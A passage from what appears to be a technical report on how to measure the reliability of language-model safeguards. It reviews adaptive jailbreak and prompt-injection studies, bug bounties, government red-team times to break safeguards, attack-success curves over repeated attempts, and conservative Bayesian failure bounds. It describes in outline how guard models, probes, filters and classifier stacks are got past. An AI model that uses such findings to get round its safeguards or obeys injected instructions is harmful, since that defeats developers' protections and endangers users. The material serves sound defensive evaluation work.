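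Only the guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and answers, greatly reduced the first attacker's success rate. The voting scheme reduced it slightly, and the other five safeguards had little effect. Some of them had looked useful in easier tests. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 behaviours when the requests were worded plainly, but none after the first attacker revised the wording. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt from an older automated attack, but none from the first attacker.

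The guard model barely helped against the second attacker, which did six times better against it than the first attacker did. Greater effort can't be the reason, because the second attacker made a thirtieth as many tries and did much worse against all the other safeguards. The added instruction, which was useless against the first attacker, protected best against the second.

An attacker using both methods would have got past the guard model in about 21% of cases, but a developer who had tested with only the first attacker would have expected 3%. The guard model is still the best of the seven, since the two attackers between them got past each of the others at least 69% of the time.

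### How well two runs of the same attack agree

Excluding the guard model leaves six safeguards, which form 15 pairs. For each pair, Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the behaviours on which the first attacker beat one safeguard with those on which it beat the other. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

Their control experiment suggests a different explanation. They ran the same attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguards, and the average correlation between runs was 0.62.

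No safeguard was present, so that correlation can only come from the behaviours, the attack and the grading. The attack elicits some behaviours from Vicuna easily and others rarely, so it tends to succeed on the same ones each time. If two runs each succeed on 74% of behaviours and correlate at 0.62, both succeed on about 67% of them, compared with 55% if the runs were independent.

Only five of the 15 pairs had a correlation above the control's 0.62, and the largest excess was 0.026. That is smaller than the uncertainty in the control, whose three estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. So the experiment provides no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness beyond the fact that some behaviours are easy to obtain. The guard model's correlations with the others were close to zero only because the attacker rarely beat it, which left little to correlate.

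The safeguards are still not independent, so multiplying their success rates would be misleading. The control is more useful for deciding what to do about the correlation. Because the overlap exists even without safeguards, replacing one safeguard with another that works differently is unlikely to remove it, but training the model itself to refuse the easy behaviours might.

### Safeguards that agree because neither does anything

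To measure the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent every safeguard all 800 final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the bare model. On these prompts, the filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1.

Two of the safeguards had identical failure records because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Each was counted as failing whenever Vicuna gave a harmful answer, so the match is not evidence of a shared weakness. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

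Block rates can also overstate how much a safeguard helps. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, or 64%. Yet almost the same prompts produced harmful answers with and without the probe, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in every comparison of this kind, which shows whether the block rate overstates or understates the safeguard's effect. They made these comparisons for only one of the three runs, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary.

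### Attacking the assembled stack

For the third quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the first attacker against several safeguards at once, any of which could block a request. They compared its success rate with a prediction from the separate tests, which was the share of behaviours on which it had beaten every one of those safeguards individually.

| Stack on Vicuna | Attacker succeeds | Predicted from separate tests | Success against the strongest member alone |
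|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and added instruction | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Filter for odd strings and vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The prediction is more conservative than multiplying the separate rates, which would give about 14% for the six-safeguard stack, but it was still too low for that stack and for all four pairs. None of the pairs did better than its stronger member alone, so the second safeguard added overhead but no measurable protection. The six together did better than their best member by about seven percentage points, less than half the improvement predicted from the separate tests.

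Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, which separate tests can't detect. Chance probably explains much of the gap, at least for the pairs. An attack that works on a behaviour in one run may fail on it in the next, and the prediction counts a behaviour only if both runs succeeded. Applied to two runs against the bare model, the same method would predict a success rate of 67%, when the true rate is 74%. The first three pairs show almost exactly that pattern, as expected if the safeguards do nothing against this attacker. When six runs all have to succeed, the prediction falls further.

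On either explanation, a developer who combines the results of separate attacks will tend to overestimate how well the stack resists attack. The error can be much larger when the attack is designed around the layers. In *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a standard attack had a 0% success rate against a layered pipeline, while one aimed at its layers succeeded 71% of the time.

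Some of the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable, because the grading was noisy. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their automated grader on the same answer again, the verdict changed 4.7% of the time. A second automated grader agreed with the first on 78% to 87% of answers. One of the researchers also read 618 answers, mostly ones that were hard for the grader, and counted 494 as harmful, compared with 402 in the automated grading. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than published. Noise of this size cannot explain the difference between 74% and 3%.

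The experiment also tested the seven safeguards in only one order. Some of them change the prompt that later ones receive, so the failure rate could be different in another order.

### The price in harmless requests

The attacker succeeded on 2% of behaviours against the full stack of seven, but the stack also refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests. It refused 398 of the 400 harmless requests in a second collection designed to reveal needless refusals.

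Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how often the assembled stack would refuse harmless requests. Of the 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone. The stack refused all 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The added instruction and the voting scheme both change what the model writes, and together they led to refusals that neither caused alone.

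The results give little reason to choose the full stack over the guard model alone. Adding the other six safeguards lowered the attacker's successes from 9 in 300 attempts to 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but raised false refusals from 26% to 83%.

On Llama-2, the full stack never failed in 300 attempts, but it also refused all 500 harmless requests, so its record is about as informative as that of a safeguard that blocks everything. The six-safeguard stack gave a more informative result. The attacker succeeded on 6.3% of behaviours, compared with a predicted 1.3% and with 5.3% against the strongest safeguard alone.

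The correlations on Llama-2 could not be interpreted because the attack succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours even without safeguards, and the three estimates for the control ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider this a general problem with their method, which is informative only when safeguards fail often. Current commercial stacks are meant to fail very rarely, so the percentages from two small 2023 models can't be applied to them, although the differences between the three quantities apply to any stack.

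### Fixed and adaptive tests of the same defences

The largest body of evidence on adaptive attackers concerns a related problem, prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in text, such as an email or web page, that an AI agent reads while working for an innocent user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

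Later studies run fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences, which shows how much the results depend on the type of attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven published defences this way. The table gives average attack success rates for an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
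|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |

PIGuard, a classifier that screens the text an agent reads, was the best of the seven defences against fixed attacks and the worst against adaptive ones. The same happened on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who used the fixed attacks to choose a defence would have picked PIGuard, which did no better against adaptive attacks than no defence at all. This weakens the case for trusting fixed attack sets more for choosing between designs than for estimating failure rates.

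The two columns come from different cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable on them. But the undefended model did about equally badly in both tests, so the selection is unlikely to explain PIGuard's rise from 3% to 34%. If we take the most successful attack on each defence instead of the average, the mean over the defences rises from 21.7% to 41.8%.

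They trained their own defence, RETA, on deliberately varied attacks. Under adaptive attack, it kept the average at 2.9%, and no single attack method exceeded 7.5%. The result on 40 cases is promising, but the people who built the defence also chose the attackers.

An attacker with very few resources also got past PIGuard. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed an automated attacker six rounds of revision and told it only how often each version had succeeded. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28% of the time. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose only from 0% to 4.6%. A low success rate for fixed attacks may also have nothing to do with the defence. The fixed attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence looked nearly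 perfect on that model.

The way an innocent user phrases a request also affects the failure rate. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded 17% of the time when the user had spelled out exactly what to do, and 54% of the time when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. An agent's operational profile therefore includes how ordinary users phrase their requests, and a defence can become less reliable as its users become more trusting.

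Some defences held up better, including Progent, which checks each action against a set of permissions rather than trying to recognise injections. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a small open model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. When the attack was adapted to Progent by hand, it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

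That last figure can't be the rate for a competent adaptive attacker, who could always go back to the fixed attack and succeed 4.2% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their low number may come from a weak attack as much as from a strong defence. Ma and colleagues' attacker succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. This is still low, and it suggests that limiting an agent's actions leaves an attacker fewer ways to succeed than screening its inputs does. An adaptive test gives only a lower bound on a defence's failure rate, because a better attacker might succeed more often.

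### How long the attacker keeps trying

The length of a test can matter as much as the attacker's skill. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot three secrets, such as an access code, and tested nine configurations, from no protection to every defence combined. The attacker was a language model with an ordinary user's access. It made ten attempts per round, for up to 500 rounds, and learned from the replies.

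One of the defences repeats the security rules at the beginning and end of the chatbot's instructions. In a test of 25 rounds it had a leak rate of 0.4%, and the worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale where 1 is complete disclosure. In a longer test it lasted until round 277, when a reply scored 0.95. All the other defences that relied on the model to protect itself also broke, as did a screen for suspicious input, and the earliest break came at round 39. Scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so extending the earlier trend would not have predicted the break.

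Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's earlier models, in which an adaptive attacker's prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The success rate rises more slowly than it would if every attempt had the same chance of success, as one would expect if some goals are harder to reach than others, but the single-attempt figure is still a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do.

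### A filter that leaked nothing

One defence in the study by Deep and colleagues, an output filter, never failed. The filter is ordinary application code that checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks any that contains text from the chatbot's instructions. The researchers ran it three times alone and three times with all the other defences, for 500 rounds each time, and report zero leaks in 15,000 attacks. At 5,000 attacks per run, six runs would make 30,000, so the 15,000 may refer to each configuration separately.

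Each run is a single campaign, and six campaigns without a success support only the claim, with 99% confidence, that this attacker would succeed in fewer than 54% of campaigns. If the runs had instead been 15,000 independent demands from a known profile, they would support a probability of failure on demand below about 0.03%, with the same confidence.

The result was zero because of how Deep and colleagues defined a leak, which neither calculation takes into account. A reply counted only if it contained one of the secrets, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of its instructions. The filter checks for the same kind of match. As long as it covers the same strings, no reply can both pass the filter and count as a leak, so even a much better attacker with a million attempts would have scored zero.

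So the result does reflect the design, but only for exact copies of the secret. For those, the filter offers much the same kind of guarantee as program variants that use different memory addresses, and checking the code would establish it better than any number of attacks. The experiment provides no evidence about leaks in which the chatbot rewords or encodes the secret, because neither the filter nor the scoring would detect them. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not test attacks spread over several messages. Their attacker learned from the scores, so it was not rewarded for finding leaks that the scoring ignored. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

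They also removed the filter from the combined defences to see what it had contributed. In 5,000 attacks, 23 replies leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10, and a single complete secret would have scored at least 0.30. When combined with the other defences, the filter had been stopping fragments of the instructions, but there is no sign that it had stopped a secret.

CaMeL and ROPE aim at a broader guarantee by tracking where each piece of information came from and preventing untrusted text from determining important actions. Ma and colleagues, several of whom also designed ROPE, describe both as immune to reworded injections if their policies are correct. But someone has to write those policies and label the sources correctly, and Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated ways to leak information despite it. The protection also covers only actions, so injected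 text can still mislead the user through the agent's summary of it. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences Ma and colleagues tested, but on four of the five models it also impaired the agent's ordinary work the most.

Safeguards against misuse can seldom rely on a fixed list, such as a list of passwords, or on tracking the source of information. Nobody can list every sentence that would help someone build a weapon, and tracking sources doesn't help when the harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the system is supposed to follow. A misuse safeguard has to judge what a request or an answer means. No check of the code can show that it will always judge correctly, so the value of a record of zero failures depends on how skilled the attackers were.

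## Red-team exercises on safeguards built for deployment

Developers can hire skilled attackers to test their safeguards. In a red-team exercise, people attack a system so that the developer learns its weaknesses before others exploit them. Some exercises are bounties, which are open to many participants and pay only for successful attacks. Companies have begun to publish the results as rates per query, which look much like a probability of failure on demand.

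### How a bounty works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise whose design later ones at Anthropic followed. It tested two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had trained the classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

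Anthropic recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. The group included university professors, professional testers and motivated beginners. About 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

Participants received a description of the system and ten forbidden questions. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets an AI system to answer most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the method got the system to answer, and $95,000 in total.

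Language models judged which answers were harmful enough to count. A version of the model without safeguards first answered each question, and a language model turned those answers into a marking scheme of key facts. Another model then marked the participants' answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half the average for answers from the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, feedback that a real attacker without expert knowledge would not have.

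The hours are also estimates. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into fixed periods and counted those in which each person used the system. They paid participants $50 each to report their hours and used the replies to calibrate the count. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because people may overstate their hours.

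None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions at the half-score standard, though nine had answers to more than six. If an answer had to be as detailed as an unrestricted one, the best participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, so the zero-failure formula gives 99% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of such people would find one. This bound treats each participant as one independent campaign and applies only to people like those Anthropic recruited, working under the same rules.

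Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. They reasonably did not count it against the classifiers, but a failure rate for the whole system would have to include it because the user still received the text.

The prototype was also far too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The researchers later built a version with far fewer refusals, but the participants never attacked it directly.

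### From 13 vulnerabilities to one

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four systems that guarded against the same kinds of weapons. Participants now had eight questions, and the top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the exercise. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got a system to answer more than five of the eight questions at the half-score standard. They divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries participants had sent.

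The last column below adds exact 95% intervals, on the assumption that vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate per query.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
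| Two such classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production: a probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

On that assumption, the count follows a Poisson distribution. The lower end of the interval is the average count that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the one observed, and the upper end is the average that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at least as low. For one vulnerability, these averages are 0.025 and 5.57, and dividing them by 198 gives the rates per thousand queries in the last row. For 13 vulnerabilities, the averages are 6.92 and 22.2, and the divisor is 695.

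The production system's rate is about a quarter of the last generation's, but the intervals mostly overlap. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is better. The two systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If both had the same underlying rate, the production system would have had one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time. The data are consistent with a real improvement, but they don't rule out chance.

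A stricter count, of only the attacks that got answers to all eight questions, also favors the production system but is just as inconclusive. There were four such attacks on the last-generation system and none on the production system. If the two systems had equal rates, that result would occur about 37% of the time.

The published rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or about 5 in a million, is lower than the share of queries that produced a harmful answer. It counts successful attack methods, each of which produced at least six harmful answers, and leaves out attacks that produced five or fewer. The rate therefore isn't a probability of failure on demand and can't be compared directly with the range of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ that IEC 61508 sets for its strictest safety level.

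### What the intervals leave out

The Poisson calculation treats queries as independent, but bounty participants learn from each blocked query. The one vulnerability found in the production system took 30 hours to discover.

Counting campaigns instead of queries makes the same result look much less impressive. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 100 people working separately sent the 198,000 queries. The success rate is then one in 100 campaigns, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 5.4%, rather than about five in a million queries.

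The vulnerability rate also depends on which users' queries are counted. Cunningham and colleagues included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people had joined the programme to use the model for other things. Some filter like this is necessary, but any cut-off affects the result. A participant who became very good at avoiding refusals might fall below 5% and be excluded. Another who sent 50,000 near-copies of a blocked message would lower the rate even though the system was no safer.

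The terms changed between exercises as well. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced limited credits with free access, gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that answered more questions. Free access may have lowered the rate by leading people to send more queries for each idea, while the sample questions and new rewards may have raised it. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, and the four systems protected three different Claude models. The researchers doubt that the choice of model had much effect on the comparison between the first two systems, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

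A bounty also counts each discovery only once, however often attackers could reuse it. The vulnerability rate can help describe how hard attack methods are to find, but not how often people will use them.

The most serious problem is that other attackers may be better than the participants. In the bounty for the system with two classifiers in sequence, nobody found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. The zero-failure formula then gives a rate of universal jailbreaks below one in about 124,000 queries, with 99% confidence. According to a footnote in the same paper, however, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

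The bounty result and the experts' result don't contradict each other, because the 99% applies only to further queries from the same kind of participants. No one found a universal jailbreak in the production system's bounty either, but participants made about a third as many queries. Taken alone, that is weaker evidence than the predecessor's clean record, which did not predict what experts could do to that system.

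### Refusals of ordinary requests

The same paper contains a per-demand figure that is much easier to defend. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the production classifiers in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

Most of the conditions for a reliability claim hold here. The inputs came from actual use, and ordinary users are not searching for harmless requests that the classifiers will refuse. The system records each refusal, so nobody has to judge whether one occurred. A month of traffic is also a large sample. If it contained a million queries, the 95% interval for the refusal rate would run from about 0.046% to 0.055%. Queries from one person tend to be alike, which widens the interval somewhat, but no single user has much influence on the total.

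The 0.05% figure includes refusals of harmful requests, so the rate of false refusals must be lower. It is also an average over all users. In earlier tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so a chemist may get more refusals than a novelist.

The 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on production queries for their own version of the last-generation design. They also compare it with 0.38% for the system of a year earlier, but those two figures are less comparable. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38% as an increase in refusals over a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 conversations. Their classifiers also followed different rules, written for chemical weapons alone. Cunningham and colleagues' two intermediate systems refused less than the production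 system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

The paper's main comparison table lists the refusal rate next to the vulnerability rate. If traffic stayed similar, Anthropic could use the refusal rate to forecast how many queries the same classifiers would refuse the following month. The number of breaks depends on who attacks and whether they already have a method, so Anthropic could not forecast it from the vulnerability rate.

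### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has its own specialists attack developers' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. These results strongly support assuming that some inputs get past every safeguard in a practical stack.

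The effort needed to get past safeguards differs between systems. The Institute compares two systems released six months apart, both tested with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system, but more than seven hours to get past the later one's safeguards, which required a new jailbreak. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

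That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but it comes from one search on each system. Suppose the chance of success were the same in every minute of searching, so that the time to a first success followed an exponential distribution. Search times on two equally hard systems would then differ by a factor of 42 or more, in either direction, about 5% of the time. This model is crude, and experienced testers probably vary less than it implies. A known weakness also no longer sufficed, which is further evidence of a real improvement. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because under the same model the later system could be anywhere from barely harder than the earlier one to more than a thousand times harder.

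The improvement was also uneven. Some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The same model was often much easier to break for requests outside biology. Users can disable the safeguards altogether on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A time to jailbreak therefore applies only to the system, kind of request, form of access and team in that test.

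### Different attackers on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) describes several exercises on much the same safeguards, which were meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic did not claim a failure rate for the safeguards. It said it expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is a claim about the effort needed to break them.

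| Attackers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions; later, some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, around 1,000 hours | Two breaks on individual tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No breaks |
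| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more on another approach | Breaks on several tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No breaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

The Institute's team got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours, while about 1,000 hours of work in the public bounty led to two narrow breaks. This is partly because success in the bounty required getting the model through a whole task, which the Institute's team had not managed reliably when the card came out. Unlike the Institute's team, bounty participants also could not connect their own programs to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. Anthropic lists this among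 its reasons for limited confidence in the result, along with the short duration of the private bounty and the small differences between the safeguards on the two models.

The public bounty produced two breaks in 100,000 attempts, or 0.02 per thousand. This rate and the last-generation rate of 0.019 in the weapons exercises aren't comparable, because a break for Fable 5 was one completed cybersecurity task, while a break in the weapons exercises was a method that answered at least six of eight questions.

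The Institute warned against comparing the "a few hours" for Fable 5 with its earlier times of 10 minutes and seven hours. Its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long tasks in which the model uses tools, so it said the time taken did not measure Fable 5's relative robustness.

### Who decides what counts as a break

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) shows how much the number of breaks can depend on how a break is defined. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the model, sent over 6,500 requests, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic found that one was a vulnerability repair, which its rules allow, and judged that the individual requests in the other ten were also allowed. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, but the testers had needed a second, weaker model for critical steps.

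The number of failures in this exercise could therefore be 11, 10, 4 or 0. Anthropic's conclusion that nobody obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone corresponds to 0, which suits the question of whether the classifiers enforce the company's rules. The count of 4 is more relevant to whether access to Fable 5.1 helped the testers reach a harmful result, but that also depends on whether the weaker model could have reached that result without it. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, in which case even those four failures would show little harm from Fable 5.1.

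Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. Four things determine the level:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain it

If the first of these scores zero, so does the whole jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it then, before any other tool could, would have counted as serious. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The severity of a failure depends on what other tools can do, so it can change even if the model and its safeguards stay the same.

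This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it makes failure counts harder to compare over time. The scores are also open to dispute, especially when the developer assigns them. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reported one such dispute. A researcher had shared examples of what looked like a successful jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

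### One attempt, fifteen or two hundred

The September card gives the most detailed recent figures on repeated attempts. They show how a failure rate depends on the number of attempts and the strength of the attacker, but they concern prompt injection, so they provide little direct evidence about misuse by the user.

The security company Gray Swan ran the first test, using 1,804 attacks that had worked well across models in public competitions. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

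| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's figures are based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so the true rate per run could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.16%. The curve also stops at 15 attempts and covers a fixed set of attacks, whereas the attacker in the Claude Opus 4.5 test adapted over a hundred attempts.

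For coding tasks, Gray Swan used an automated attacker that it had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan then repeated the test with a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the results with Anthropic's prompt-injection probes switched on and the models reasoning before they answered.

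| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts that succeeded | Earlier attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

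Against the earlier attacker, Fable 5.1 failed on about 2% of attempts but in 45% of scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent 2% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 98% of scenarios. The successes were concentrated in fewer than half of them, so neither percentage can be calculated from the other. The ratio between the two percentages was larger in a similar test in which agents operated a computer through its screen. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 (0.07%), but they broke two of the 14 scenarios (14%).

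Sonnet 5 had looked more than twenty times as robust as Fable 5.1 per attempt, but it was slightly less robust against the stronger attacker. Its failure rate rose about 175-fold, while Fable 5.1's rose about sixfold. A generous safety factor of ten applied to the earlier results would have been enough for Fable 5.1 but far too small for Sonnet 5.

Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive, since real attackers rarely get to train on the exact situation they will face, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. That is a good reason not to read 12.80% as a forecast for real use, and it also applies to the earlier attacker's 2.05%, because that attacker trained on the test scenarios too.

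When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the stronger test without probes, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were among these, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The flagged requests may have been harder to resist, so this does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have withstood them. But the classifier, a safeguard against misuse by users, sent most requests to a model that was vulnerable to injected instructions, and testing the classifier or the model alone would not have revealed this.

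## What records of real use show, and how long they stay valid

After release, a developer can also look at what people did with the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In the hacking cases, the company found no malicious activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos.

This clean record could mean that the safeguards worked. But Fable 5 had been available for less than three months, and hackers may not have needed it because they were getting a lot done with other Claude models. Somebody may also have misused Fable 5 without Anthropic noticing.

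Even if the safeguards are responsible for such a record, it may contain few demands. Millions of conversations about recipes and spreadsheets provide no evidence about how the safeguards handle harmful requests. If 50 people each made a serious attempt and the safeguards stopped all of them, the zero-failure formula would support only the claim that the probability of failure on demand is below 8.8%, at 99% confidence.

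### Combining a short record with earlier evidence

Developers usually have other reasons to trust a system, such as tests before release. A Bayesian assessor can include this evidence in a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible pfd seemed before the system went into use. Few experts can state a complete prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference they state only part of it, and the assessor assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that part.

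Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011), after seeing an informal version of it in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The reasoning there was roughly that if we are fairly confident the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, we can treat the weaker claim that it is below 10⁻³ as certain.

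To check this, suppose an assessor has confidence 1−x that the pfd is at most y. In the least favourable case, the pfd is exactly y with probability 1−x, and with probability x the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

(1−x) · y + x

For this to be 10⁻³ when y is 10⁻⁴, the assessor must be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim, so the informal argument works only for someone who is already almost certain of that claim.

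Use without failures helps a great deal, because a system that always fails can't survive even one demand. Take an assessor who is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005. Before any use, the formula gives 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, the least favourable prior puts the doubtful 1% on a pfd of about 2%. A much worse system would probably have failed by now, and a much better one would do less damage. A system with a pfd of 2% gets through 50 demands about 36% of the time, and one with a pfd of 0.0005 does so 97.5% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the next demand fails is at most

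(0.99 · 0.975 · 0.0005 + 0.01 · 0.361 · 0.0202) / (0.99 · 0.975 + 0.01 · 0.361) ≈ 0.00057

The table gives Bishop and colleagues' results for this and other starting points.

| Demands without failure | 90% confident in 0.0005 | 95% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

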